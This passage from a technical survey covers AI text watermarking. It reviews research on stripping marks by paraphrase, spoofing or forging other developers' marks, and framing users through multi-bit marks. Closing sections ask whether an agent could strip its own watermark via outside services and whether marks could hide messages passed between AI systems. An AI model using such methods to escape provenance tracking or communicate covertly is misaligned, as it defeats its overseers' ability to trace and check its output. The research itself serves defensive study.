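A model can also put a detectable pattern into its text through its probabilities alone, without help from the sampler. In *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2024) do this with three models. The first takes the user's prompt and writes an instruction for marking the answer. The second receives the prompt and this instruction and writes the reply, perhaps with some rare words or a changed sentence structure. The third is trained to distinguish marked replies from unmarked ones. The researchers tested 25 pairings of instructing and writing models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek, and report that the mark carried over between models and survived both fine-tuning and attempts to disrupt it through prompts.

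A mark of this sort differs from a token-level watermark in ways that limit what the experiment can show. It has no secret cryptographic key, and its detector is a trained classifier, so researchers have to measure the false positive rate by experiment, whereas they can calculate the rate for a green-list test in advance. Dasgupta and colleagues describe an instruction's strength by how far it moves the model's output from what it would otherwise have been. The mark consists of that shift, so someone with enough samples of marked and unmarked text could presumably find it, as the classifier does. An undetectable watermark, as Christ and colleagues define it, must avoid any such visible shift.

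Still, the system shows that current models can follow an instruction to write fluent text in a way that another program recognises. That ability matters more for hidden messages than for imitating a developer's watermark, because the writing model and the detector share a pattern they chose. Imitating a keyed watermark would require learning somebody else's pattern, and researchers have had to train models specifically to do this.

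None of these experiments tests whether a model can evade a real watermark. Jang and colleagues and Arabi and colleagues used no watermark. Dasgupta and colleagues had their models add a mark on request, and Desyatirikov looked for Claude's mark from outside, without access to Anthropic's detector. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had a model try to keep a keyed watermark out of its own text while the key holder's detector scored the result. Such a study would have to compare a model that knows about its watermark with one that does not, on the same tasks, and check writing quality as well as the detector score. Researchers could already run it on an open model with the public SynthID-Text code, and they would hold the key themselves.

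## Stripping: when a watermark can be removed

Stripping means changing watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it, while keeping the text's meaning and quality. The quality condition is essential because anyone can defeat a detector by turning the text into gibberish. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes a watermark as robust if evading it takes substantial changes to the text, especially to its meaning.

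A test that finds no watermark does not show that anyone stripped one. The text may never have had a watermark, the person checking may have used the wrong detector, ordinary editing may have weakened the mark, or another developer's model may have rewritten the text and left a different mark.

### Negative results without stripping

Much AI text is never marked. Anthropic promises marking from the first day only for Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026, so Claude text from earlier in 2026 may well be unmarked. Models that people run on their own computers also produce a lot of unmarked text, since users can choose a sampler without a watermark.

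A watermark can also be present but go undetected. The detectors described so far need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, as the model that wrote the text. Tokenizers split text differently, so "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5 and three for TinyLlama. In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) tested detection with the wrong tokenizer at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 100 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and detection of a green list fell from 99.6 per cent to between 1.3 and 1.7 per cent. Trying several tokenizers helps only if the right one is among them, and trying six raised the false positive rate to almost 6 per cent unless the checker tightened the threshold.

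Light editing does little to weaken detection. Wang and Li deleted about 15 per cent of the words at random and reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked passage scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. After the deletions, the green list and SynthID-Text both stayed above 0.998. Wang and Li add that a high AUROC does not guarantee that edited passages still clear a threshold set on unedited text. A human editor who reworks every sentence also changes far more than random deletion does.

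A watermark can be replaced when a second watermarked model rewrites the text. In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) generated short passages with a weak green-list watermark, which the detector caught 99.9 per cent of the time. After an unmarked model paraphrased the passages, the detector still caught 71.7 per cent. When the paraphrasing model added its own weak green-list mark, that figure fell to 52.8 per cent, and the second detector found the new mark in only 19.8 per cent. When the second mark was strong, the detectors found the first mark in 4.1 per cent of passages and the second in 97.4 per cent. The marks interfere with each other because each biases the same word choices toward its own pattern.

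A text whose watermark has been replaced with another developer's still carries evidence of AI involvement, but that evidence points to the wrong developer. The first developer's test would also fail to detect the text.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, given two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without clearly damaging the text. The paper distinguishes these from weak watermarks, which need to survive only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a certain fraction of the words. The theorem applies even if the attacker knows neither the key nor the scheme and has no other model as good as the marked one.

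The proof uses a function Q(x, y) that scores the quality of a response y to a prompt x from 0 to 1. The attacker starts with a marked response and succeeds by producing any response that the detector doesn't flag and that scores at least as high. The new response can differ in meaning, so if the prompt asked for an essay, a different essay that would earn the same grade is enough. This makes the attacker's task easier than stripping, which also has to preserve the meaning. The prompt could include that requirement, but then fewer responses would qualify, and the second assumption would be harder to meet.

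The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality, at least up to the marked model's level. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing it, so a model that can write good answers should also be able to recognise them. An attacker could even ask the marked model to grade the answers. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) note in *Watermarking in the Sand*, their blog post on the result, that the watermark would not interfere, because a grade is a single number or a yes or no, which has too little entropy to hold a mark. The argument is more convincing for a school essay than for a long technical report, where a judge could easily miss an error that a change introduced.

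The second assumption is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality. Many of the changes may lower it, since the judge can reject those. But the good responses must be connected, so that a series of acceptable changes could lead from any one of them to any other. If the attacker keeps making acceptable changes at random, they will eventually be about as likely to reach any given good response as if they had started from a different one. Mathematicians call the number of steps this takes the mixing time.

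The conclusion follows because whatever makes the changes has no access to the key, and the developer did not choose the key with those changes in mind. After enough steps, the text is in effect a random good response, independent of the key. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags such a text at most 1 per cent of the time, whatever the detector's design.

A low false positive rate therefore makes the attack possible. A detector is useful only if it flags almost none of the text that the marked model did not write, so it must treat the great majority of good responses to a prompt as unmarked. A developer could defeat the attack by flagging most good responses, but the detector would then flag too much text from other sources to be trusted.

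In its basic version, the theorem gives the attacker a success probability of about

(1 − ε) / 2

where ε is the false positive rate. At 1 per cent, this is 49.5 per cent. The division by two arises because the basic version makes its assumption about changes only for responses of at least roughly median quality. If the assumption also holds for lower-quality responses, the probability approaches 1 − ε, or 99 per cent. The number of changes the attacker must try grows with t/q, where t is the mixing time and q is the chance that a change keeps the quality. The theorem leaves t as an unknown, so it does not tell anyone how expensive the attack would be on a real essay.

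The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but such a prompt also leaves no room for a watermark. A harder case, which the proof excludes by assumption, is a task whose good answers fall into separate groups with no acceptable version in between, such as a theorem that can be proved in either of two ways. Small changes would never lead from one proof strategy to the other, so a watermark carried by the choice of strategy might survive. This would not protect token-level watermarks, because they are in the wording, which can vary within each group.

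Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token news articles generated by Llama-2-7B. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, roughly the level that 5 per cent of unmarked texts would exceed. They chose the length of the attack to reach that level, and expected a longer attack to lower the score further. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 compare the texts before and after, counting a strong preference for the new version as +1 and for the old one as −1. The averages for the three watermarks were between −0.07 and −0.09. That is a small loss of quality, but the averages cover only successful attacks and count mild preferences as zero.

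The quality of the attack's output came mostly from the ability to reject bad changes, not from substituting a better writer. When the weaker model that made the changes wrote articles by itself, GPT-4 rated the watermarked text much better in all 40 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy, because better models make better judges and suggest better changes. Edelman and colleagues write that stronger models do not make watermarks easier to embed. Zhang and colleagues also imagine a model so capable that it can meet any number of arbitrary extra conditions in a prompt. With enough conditions, only one good response would remain, leaving the sampler no choice in which to place a mark. They considered this beyond the models of 2023, and their general claim that progress favours the attacker is a conjecture.

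They still think a weak watermark that survives copying can be used to keep AI text out of training data or to catch people who make no effort to hide where a text came from.

### A mark in the weights

A sampler watermark offers no protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the watermark in the weights instead, and proves that an attacker with limited knowledge cannot remove it without ruining the model.

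The last layer of a language model adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to each token's logit. The developer adds a small random amount to every bias, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation ε (a watermark setting here, not an error rate), and keeps these amounts as the key. Tokens with a positive amount then appear slightly more often in everything the model writes. To check a text, the detector adds up the amounts for each distinct token. The total should be near zero for unrelated text and grow with length for marked text.

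The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the mark moves the point a distance of about ε√n. Moving the point straight back would remove the mark efficiently, but the attacker does not know the direction. In so many dimensions, a guess is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the right direction. The attacker therefore has to move the point nearly √n times as far as the developer did, which takes it so far from the original that the model writes badly. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, √n is 500. The theorem holds only up to a constant factor, so this figure indicates only the scale.

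The guarantee assumes that an attacker who has seen the marked model considers the original equally likely to lie in every direction from it. In effect, the attacker must know nothing about good text beyond what they can learn from the marked model. An attacker who had an unmarked earlier version, or who could train a comparable model, would know more. Christ and colleagues accept this limit and cite the impossibility theorem as a reason for it.

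The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has a reliable judge of quality, whereas Christ and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks much of the knowledge such a judge would supply. They also study different attacks. Christ and colleagues' theorem covers an attacker who alters the model's weights before it generates text, and for detection from text the proof also assumes that the attacker alters only the last layer's biases. The theorem gives no guarantee against someone who rewrites the text afterwards.

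Tests on two small OPT models support a more modest version of the claim. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80 per cent of marked responses of about 300 tokens. Adding random noise as large as the mark left detection above 80 per cent once ε reached 0.6. At ε = 1, noise twice as large as the mark reduced the quality score to zero, compared with about 60 out of 100 for the unmarked model, while detection remained at 50 per cent or more. But random noise is a crude attack, and the mathematical guarantee is weak at this scale because at ε = 0.3 it requires at least 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100.

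### How current schemes fare

The most systematic recent comparison is *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attackers by the information they have and assumes that none knows the key or the model's weights. Some have only the marked text. Others also have the prompt that produced it, or can see the marked model's token probabilities. More ambitious attackers first collect enough output to infer part of the watermark's rule, a step *MarkSec* calls stealing, and then use what they have learned to remove or forge the mark.

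The main tests, run in April 2026, cover six watermarks on three open models with seven to eight billion parameters each. The watermarks are the green list; SynthID-Text; Unigram, which uses a single green list for every context; SIR, whose pattern depends on the meaning of the preceding text; and UW and DIP, which rearrange the token probabilities in ways meant to preserve them on average. Li and colleagues set the detectors' target false positive rate at 1 per cent.

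They report two measures of success. The removal rate is the share of initially detected passages that the detector misses after the attack. The joint rate is the share of all passages that changed from detected to undetected and received a score of at least 3 from Prometheus, an open model trained to grade text. The table gives results for plain rewriting, in which another language model rewrote the passage without adding a watermark. The figures are averages over the three models on prompts taken from web text.

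| Watermark | Detected before | Removed, as a share of those detected | Removed with acceptable quality, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Unigram | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| SIR | 72% | 81% | 55% |
| UW | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| DIP | 79% | 94% | 70% |
| SynthID-Text | 97% | 89% | 82% |

SynthID-Text was the easiest to detect before the rewrite and had the highest joint rate after it. SIR had the lowest joint rate, mostly because the detector had missed 28 per cent of its passages before the rewrite, and those could not count as successful removals.

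Li and colleagues warn that removal rates alone can overstate an attack's strength. One method, which edits individual words using the watermarked model's probabilities, removed SynthID-Text from 186 of 191 detected passages on two of the models, but only 49 of the results were of acceptable quality. Plain rewriting removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 of those results were acceptable. On the web-text prompts, plain rewriting also had the highest joint rate of removal and acceptable quality, although another method had a higher average removal rate.

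The joint rate can mislead in the opposite direction. On a second set of prompts, the detector found the mark in only 113 of 200 SynthID-Text passages before rewriting. Rewriting removed it from 112 of these, and 104 of those rewrites were acceptable. The joint rate was therefore just 52 per cent (104 of 200), even though only one detected mark survived.

For removing a watermark, access to another capable writer seems to matter more than knowing how the mark works, at least for the green-list scheme. Li and colleagues tested five stealing-based removal methods, which use prior knowledge of the mark, in four settings. The best one beat the strongest general rewriting method by 13 and 3 percentage points in two settings and lost by 3 and 2 points in the others. The remaining four did worse than general rewriting in every setting.

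These figures are not estimates for Claude or Gemini, because the test used SynthID-Text's simple average score instead of the Bayesian one, and the companies' own settings may differ. An automatic grader judged the quality, with no human ratings as a check. Still, the results agree with both companies' statements that thorough rewriting can defeat their watermarks.

A watermark is much harder to detect after heavy rewriting than after light rewriting. In Wang and Li's experiments, SynthID-Text kept an AUROC of 0.98 after a simple paraphraser reworded each sentence, but only 0.79 after the language model Mistral-7B rewrote the whole passage. *OpenMarkX* (2025) presents a watermark for the outputs of open models and agents. Under two settings of a paraphrasing model, it kept AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.87, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the best earlier method. But when the attacker also had the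 private detector, the share of passages detected fell to 3 per cent. This is a reason to keep detectors private, although doing so makes it harder for everyone else to check text for watermarks.

Repeated rewriting removes still more. *Chainwash* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the green list adapted to a diffusion language model, which fills in the words of a text in any order instead of from left to right. The detector caught 87.9 per cent of the 1,605 original texts. After one rewrite by an unmarked model it caught between 14 and 41 per cent, depending on the model and the style, and after five rewrites 4.86 per cent. The detection threshold allows 5 per cent false positives, so the last figure is about what one would expect for unmarked text. Elsewhere, however, the paper puts the averages after five rewrites in the low teens, which would leave a faint signal.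 The study also used a weaker watermark than the scheme's designers did, so a stronger one might survive longer.

### When the marked model does the rewriting

In MarkSec and *Chainwash*, the model that rewrote the text added no mark of its own. But when a marked model rewrites its own text, the new words come from the same sampler with the same key. The old mark may disappear, but the sampler adds a new one.

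Wang and Li compared rewriting by models that add no watermark with rewriting by models that add the same watermark as the original. Their watermark, ByteMark, places its pattern in the bytes that encode a text's characters, so models with different tokenizers can share one mark and one detector. They had other models rewrite marked passages from a small model. With Mistral-7B as the rewriter, the AUROC was 0.835 when it added no mark and 0.989 when it added the same mark. With DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, the figures were 0.750 and above 0.999. This is a single experiment on short passages with a new kind of watermark, but the result should carry over to SynthID-Text because it depends only on the new text having enough entropy and passing through the marking sampler.

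The impossibility theorem does not cover this case either. Its proof assumes that the changes are independent of the key, which is true when an outside program proposes them. When a marked model proposes them, the sampler biases each change toward the key's pattern, so the text may well still be marked after a long series of changes. The model can judge quality, since its grades carry no mark, but it cannot supply the independent changes.

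Without the theorem, it is an open question whether a model could strip its own mark by rewriting. It could still write so predictably that the sampler had little room to embed the mark, as the previous section described, though this would probably make the writing worse. But asking it to paraphrase its last answer should just produce another marked answer.

An agent with tools has more options, because it can run programs, call online services and pass work to other models. The final wording of a document may therefore come from a system outside the developer's control. If that system adds no mark, the rewriting studies apply, and detection would often fail. If it belongs to another developer who marks text, the new mark may replace the old one. If the agent instead passes the text to another model from the same developer, the rewritten text probably receives the same kind of mark again,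 perhaps with the same key, as Desyatirikov's tests suggest for some Claude models.

An agent's options therefore depend heavily on its permissions. If it can reach only its developer's models and tools that store or send text, it has no independent source of new wording. An agent that has open internet access, or can run an open model on a computer, has the same options as a person with that access. In either case, the rewriting involves an action beyond writing the text, such as calling an outside service, and the operator can block or record that action.

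A shared standard would reduce the number of models that rewrite text without watermarking it. If many developers adopted a scheme like ByteMark with a common key, a text could pass from one company's model to another's and stay detectable. But the scheme could not cover models whose operators declined to take part, and many organisations would have to guard the same key. Wang and Li note that a single leak would expose every participant's watermark.

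Agents can also lose watermarks in routine work. Wang and Li had three models with different tokenizers write successive parts of the same document, all using the same key. Detectors for two token-level watermarks found the signal only in the part written with their own tokenizer. Multi-agent systems often divide writing and revision among different models, so a missing watermark alone doesn't show whether any of them meant to remove it.

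## Spoofing: when text can be made to carry a false mark

Spoofing means making a detector attribute text to a model that did not write it. Unlike stripping, which removes evidence, spoofing creates false evidence that a detector will report even when it works as designed. Spoofing can happen in three ways, which harm different people.

The most ambitious kind of spoofing is to forge a mark on new text. A model learns the statistical pattern of another developer's watermark and then writes in that pattern. This mainly harms the other developer, whose model appears to have written something it would have refused to write. It also harms readers who trust that model if they believe a fake because of the mark. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* points out that large amounts of falsely marked text would also make the detector unreliable for everyone.

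Altering a text that already carries a genuine mark takes much less skill than forging one. The mark remains, so the altered words are attributed to the model even though it never wrote them. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. It harms the developer, and it can harm readers who act on the altered words.

If a multi-bit watermark carries an account number, an attacker can also try to alter it so that it identifies an innocent customer, who may then lose their account or face an investigation. Anthropic's text watermark identifies no user, so it cannot be misused this way, but several published schemes are designed to carry such numbers.

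### Learning another model's watermark

A token-level watermark normally comes from the sampler. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrated that a network can learn to produce the same pattern by itself, with an ordinary sampler and no key. The paper used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, and tested it on the green list, Aaronson's method, and a Fixed-Sampling scheme. In the version that matters for spoofing, the student learns only from samples of the teacher's text. The main experiments used 640,000 samples of 256 tokens each from a watermarked Llama 2 7B.

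Gu and colleagues report the strength of a mark as a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. Unmarked text has a median of 0.5. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the median was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the teacher and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the student. The student's mark was weaker, but still far beyond the usual threshold of z > 4, which corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. When the list depended on two preceding tokens, the teacher's mark was just as strong, but the student's median rose to 0.1. With Aaronson's method, the student's median rose from 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ with a window of two tokens to 0.3 with a window of four.

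The likely reason is that a longer window creates many more contexts, each with its own pattern to learn. This slows learning but doesn't rule it out. In a variant where the student could see the teacher's probabilities, training five times as long on more data lowered the two-token figure from 0.1 to 0.012. Gu and colleagues saw no sign that further training would stop helping.

The students also lost the ability to produce the mark after further training on at most 41 million tokens of ordinary web text, a quarter of what they had needed to learn it. A model that had learned another developer's watermark might therefore lose it the next time somebody trained it for an unrelated purpose.

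Gu and colleagues then simulated an attack on a developer's reputation. The victim was Llama 2-Chat 7B with a green-list watermark, and the student was Alpaca-7B, a model with weaker safeguards. The researchers collected 52,000 answers from the victim, filtered out the refusals and trained the student on the rest. The student then gave harmful answers to 71 per cent of a set of toxic questions, while the victim gave none. The harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 at a median length of 593 tokens. A detector set to a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag most of them as watermarked, but a detector that requires z > 4 would miss most of them. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark should be used only to show that text is machine-generated, never to blame a particular model.

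Later work needed fewer samples. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000, and its forgeries often passed the detector at about the same rate as genuine text. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector accepted 75 per cent of the book reports written by a green-list version of Llama 3.1 8B and 70 per cent of the forged ones. For creative writing, it accepted 82 per cent of the genuine texts and 93 per cent of the forgeries. With SynthID-Text, 84 per cent of the creative-writing forgeries imitating one model passed, compared with 98 per cent of that model's genuine texts. For a second model, the figures were 89 and 97 per cent.

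On book reports, however, the SynthID forgeries failed. Only 13 and 6 per cent passed, compared with 9 and 7 per cent of unmarked text from the same attacking models. This undercuts the paper's claim that the method has a universal ability to imitate watermarks. The detector's threshold was also labelled as accepting 1 per cent of unmarked text, but it accepted between 6 and 15 per cent across the experiments. An and colleagues measured how fluent the forgeries were, but not whether they conveyed what a forger would want.

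In the comparison runs, training a model on marked text without the further steps of the method left enough of the mark for 38 to 65 per cent of the model's creative writing to pass as marked. Researchers call this inheritance radioactivity. A company that trains a model on a rival's marked output could therefore give it a partial copy of the rival's watermark by accident.

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) set attacking models the harder task of rewriting an unmarked text so that the detector classified it as marked, while keeping its meaning. A rewrite counted as keeping the meaning if it scored above 0.7 on an automatic similarity scale. The training set was 100 pairs, each with an unmarked text and a marked model's rewrite of it. The study tested five attacking models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, against six watermarks. Success rates on 400 new texts ranged from 29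 to 62 per cent.

The table shows the average success rate across the five attacking models. EWD and SWEET are green-list schemes that take entropy into account, and PF and PMark are designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. "Distillation" is Gu and colleagues' method with 10,000 samples.

| Watermark | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs | Distillation, 10,000 samples | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
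| Green list | 55% | 51% | 15% |
| Unigram | 53% | 23% | 1% |
| EWD | 54% | 49% | 24% |
| SWEET | 53% | 36% | 25% |
| PF | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| PMark | 32% | 21% | 15% |

DITTO does much worse here than in its own paper, partly because its rewrites often lose the original meaning. With DITTO's strongest attacking model and the EWD watermark, 94 per cent of the rewrites passed the detector, but only 56 per cent both passed and kept the meaning. Plain distillation did better and slightly beat RLSpoofer in three of the thirty combinations of model and watermark.

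RLSpoofer's results are more reliable for some schemes than for others. Against PF, doubling the training set from 100 pairs to 200 cut one model's success rate from 61 to 25 per cent, which suggests that the model had not really learned the pattern. Huang and colleagues did not test SynthID. But the results for the green-list family are consistent across all five models, and any customer could collect 100 rewrites. A developer who uses such a scheme therefore can't rely on the amount of data needed to deter forgers.

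### Making a mark name someone else

Until recently, researchers had foreseen but not demonstrated that an attacker could change a multi-bit mark to point to a chosen person. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) showed in *Pin It on Anyone* that attackers without the key can rewrite a text so that the decoder reads an account number they choose. They call this targeted displacement. They tested five published schemes on text from four open models, using accounts they simulated locally.

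The clearest results are for MPAC, a scheme in which each word choice counts as a vote for one bit of the account number. With numbers of 8 or 16 bits, 96 to 100 per cent of the rewritten 200-token texts decoded to exactly the chosen number. An ordinary paraphrase matched about half the bits, as expected by chance. At 32 bits, success fell short of the theoretical limit because 200 tokens contain too few votes for each bit. The other schemes differed in how many accounts the attacker had to control. One could be spoofed with a single account, while RSBH required a large group.

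Batorski and colleagues also prove, under symmetry assumptions about the scheme, that some targets are out of reach. Take an 8-bit account number and an attacker with one account, whose own number differs from the victim's in four places. The attacker does not know which bit any given word choice votes for, so every way of placing the four differences looks the same. There are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

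such placements, and the attacker's chance of hitting the right one is at most 1 in 70, or 1.4 per cent. If the two numbers differ in all eight places, only one placement is possible and the limit disappears. Each extra account with a different number helps the attacker to tell the bits apart, and with eight accounts the researchers reached randomly chosen targets.

The rewrites kept the topic and some of the wording of the originals but drifted from their content. Two language models graded faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the rewrites between 2.3 and 3.2, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases. This drift would be a problem for a plagiarist, but someone who wants to falsely attribute a damaging text to someone else may not care much about the details.

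A more important limit is that the researchers' attacker knew the scheme and its settings, its own account numbers, the full next-token probabilities for those accounts, and the same model's probabilities without a watermark. Anyone can get the unmarked probabilities if the model's weights are public, but for a closed model, Batorski and colleagues regard this as an insider threat. A provider could remove much of what the attacker relies on by hiding the account numbers, changing the key's labels from account to account, or withholding probabilities. The researchers also warn against treating a decoded account number alone as conclusive evidence.

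### Why a robust mark protects malicious edits

Spoofing by altering a marked text requires none of this learning. It works because developers want a watermark to survive editing, and a detector cannot distinguish harmless edits from malicious ones.

Take the 200-token passage from the first section, in which 90 tokens are green, γ is 0.25 and z is about 6.5. Suppose that it is a leaflet about a medicine, that it contains the words "do not take this with alcohol", and that somebody deletes "not". If each word is one token and each green list depends on the previous token, the edit destroys two pairs, "do not" and "not take", and creates one, "do take". In the worst case for the watermark, both lost pairs were green and the new one is red. That leaves 88 green tokens out of 199, where chance alone would give 49.75 with a standard deviation of 6.11:

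z = (88 − 49.75) / 6.11 ≈ 6.3

The leaflet still passes easily, although it now gives dangerous advice. Deleting a superfluous "very" would have changed the count by the same amount. A developer could design a mark that breaks at the first edit, but then correcting a typo would destroy it too.

*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of this conflict by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase marked texts and, separately, insert malicious content into them. For the green list, the average AUROC was 0.93 for recognising the mark after a paraphrase, but 0.50 for recognising malicious alteration, which is no better than guessing. Tying the mark to the meaning of the text, as SIR does, did not help: SIR scored between 0.34 and 0.45 on the altered texts. Such schemes give similar texts similar marks, and by most automatic measures, removing one "not" leaves a text very similar to the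 original.

### Defences and their costs

Gu and colleagues tried a simple defence against forgery: marking text with more than one key. When half the training samples were marked with one green-list key and half with another, the student's median p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.01 for the first key and 0.03 for the second. The student learned both marks, but weakly. However, the detector has to try every key, so, as with trying several tokenizers, the developer needs a stricter threshold and will miss more genuine text.

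Cryptographic signatures give a much stronger guarantee. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, the model first writes a stretch of text normally. The software hashes this text, signs the hash with the developer's private key, and hides the signature in the text that follows. For each bit of the signature, it repeatedly samples a short block of tokens until the block's hash gives the right bit. As with C2PA metadata, anyone can check the signature but only the developer can produce one. An error-correcting code compensates for some blocks where the model has too little choice of tokens to encode the right bit.

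The paper proves that any text that passes this check must share a long unbroken run of tokens with something the model wrote. This rules out forging a mark on new text, even for an attacker who has collected many genuine samples. Anyone can still copy a complete signed run and surround it with other words, so a careful checker would have to find which part of a document carries the signature. The mark is also guaranteed to survive only if a long enough run stays intact. Deleting "not" from the signed part of the leaflet would break the signature, but so would correcting a typo there.

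Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, measured the drawbacks of this in practice. The signature needed about 1,000 tokens of text, and replacing 30 per cent of the eligible words with synonyms destroyed it. Marking the text also severely damaged its quality. Perplexity, which measures how surprising another model finds a text, rose from about 5 to 1,885. The model's score fell from 81 per cent to 1 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 55 per cent to zero on a programming test. The designers had proved that their watermark leaves the text practically indistinguishable from ordinary output, provided that every block contains enough entropy. A small model answering mathematics questions probably fails to meet that condition most of the time.

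VOW itself addresses a different risk, that the company holding the key lies about the result of a check. A company accused of producing a harmful text has an obvious interest in the answer. Luan and colleagues let an outsider run the test without seeing the key and without showing the company the text:

1. The company publishes a signed record that fixes the key (without revealing it) and the exact rules of the test.
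2. The outsider disguises each pair of context and token in the text mathematically and sends the disguised pairs to the company.
3. The company's service applies the key to them and returns the results with a proof that it used the key in the record.
4. The outsider checks the proof, removes the disguise, counts the green tokens and calculates the result.

The service can refuse to answer, but it can't make a wrong answer pass the check. The outsider can give the text and the exchange to a court or another reviewer, who can confirm the result without the company's help. With a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the test caught 99.4 per cent of marked 200-token texts and flagged six unmarked texts in a million. The exchange contains about 13.5 times as much data as the text. The underlying green-list watermark causes the usual small loss of quality, and paraphrasing still defeats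 it.

Such a record establishes that the text passes this test under this key, but not who wrote it. Luan and colleagues let a program without the key query the detector while it assembled a text. The result passed in all 1,000 trials against VOW and in 90 to 100 per cent of trials against two other green-list schemes, so a forger with access to the detector can succeed without the key or any training on samples. This gives developers reason to keep detectors private to guard against forgery as well as stripping. VOW makes a forger's queries hard to police, because the disguise that protects the outsider's text also prevents the service from noticing a suspicious series of them.

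Neither signatures nor verifiable detection can show whether someone has added harmful words to a genuine text. DualGuard tries to detect such additions with two watermarks. A small trained network computes both from the recent text, so that they agree when the content is harmless and diverge when it is malicious. While the model writes, the software normally uses the standard watermark and switches to the second if the text turns malicious. If a detector later finds malicious content that carries the second watermark, the model probably wrote it, and if that watermark is absent, somebody probably inserted the content afterwards.

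In the main tests, DualGuard recognised maliciously altered text with an average AUROC of 0.93, while the other schemes stayed near 0.5. But at a realistic threshold, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it caught between 26 and 78 per cent of the altered texts, depending on the model and the kind of text. Deciding whether the model or an outsider was responsible was harder, and at the same rate it succeeded for 38 to 52 per cent of texts. Li and colleagues kept only alterations that a separate classifier recognised as malicious. Removing the "not" from the leaflet adds no offensive word, and these results give little reason to think that DualGuard would detect it. The results also do not measure protection against a model that has learned the watermark from samples.

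### What a model would need

To forge another model's watermark, a model would first need samples of that model's text, watermarked with one or a few keys. An agent with paid access could collect these like any other customer. It would then need a way to reproduce the watermark in its own writing. Gu, An, Huang and their colleagues did this by training a model or by adjusting its probabilities from outside. None of them tested whether a model could write in another's keyed watermark after only reading marked text, which is the only option for a model that cannot run a training job. Even if it could, its replies would pass through its own developer's sampler, which might add a second mark.

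In these experiments, the researchers held the key and checked whether the forgeries had worked. A model without a detector would have to guess, and with success rates like RLSpoofer's, it would often be wrong. Displacement is an exception. Batorski and colleagues' attacker could estimate its chance of success without the key, and whenever it calculated a probability of one, the decoder read the chosen number.

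Framing a person also requires that the person's provider use a multi-bit watermark, and that the attacker know the victim's account number and have everything that Batorski and colleagues supplied in their experiment. The language model played a small part in that experiment. It was asked to rewrite a text faithfully, with no mention of a watermark, while a separate program limited its choice of words. The model's part was also small in the learned forgeries, where researchers chose the target, collected the samples and ran the training. These studies show that the forgeries are possible, but not that a model would think of them or could carry them out alone.

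Altering a text that already carries a mark is the least demanding way to spoof. An agent that edits documents written by another company's model already has the marked text and can change it without the key or a detector. In the DualGuard experiments, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 all made such alterations using only their ordinary writing ability, after the researchers gave them the texts and told them what to do.

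## Repurposing: when a mark could carry a hidden message

Repurposing means using a marker, or a pattern that resembles one, to carry a message the marker's owner did not intend. Unlike stripping and spoofing, which damage the evidence of where a text came from, repurposing can leave that evidence intact. A model that could do this might pass information to another AI system in text that its developer had read and approved.

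### How watermarking relates to steganography

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks innocent, so that nobody suspects the message is there. In text, it depends on the same free choices as a token-level watermark. After "today is cold and", few readers care whether the next word is "grey" or "overcast", so a program can choose between them by a secret rule, and anyone who knows the rule can later check the result. A watermark combines many such choices to show whether a certain system was involved, while steganography uses them to encode a message. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, place the two on a spectrum and suggest thinking of steganography as a watermarking scheme run many times over.

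Watermarking and steganography also share their mathematics. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) presents a code whose output looks random to anyone without the key, but which the key holder can decode even after someone changes part of it. This code works for both undetectable watermarks and steganography. The watermark in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* hides a digital signature in the text, and *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) points out that this implicitly relies on a steganographic scheme.

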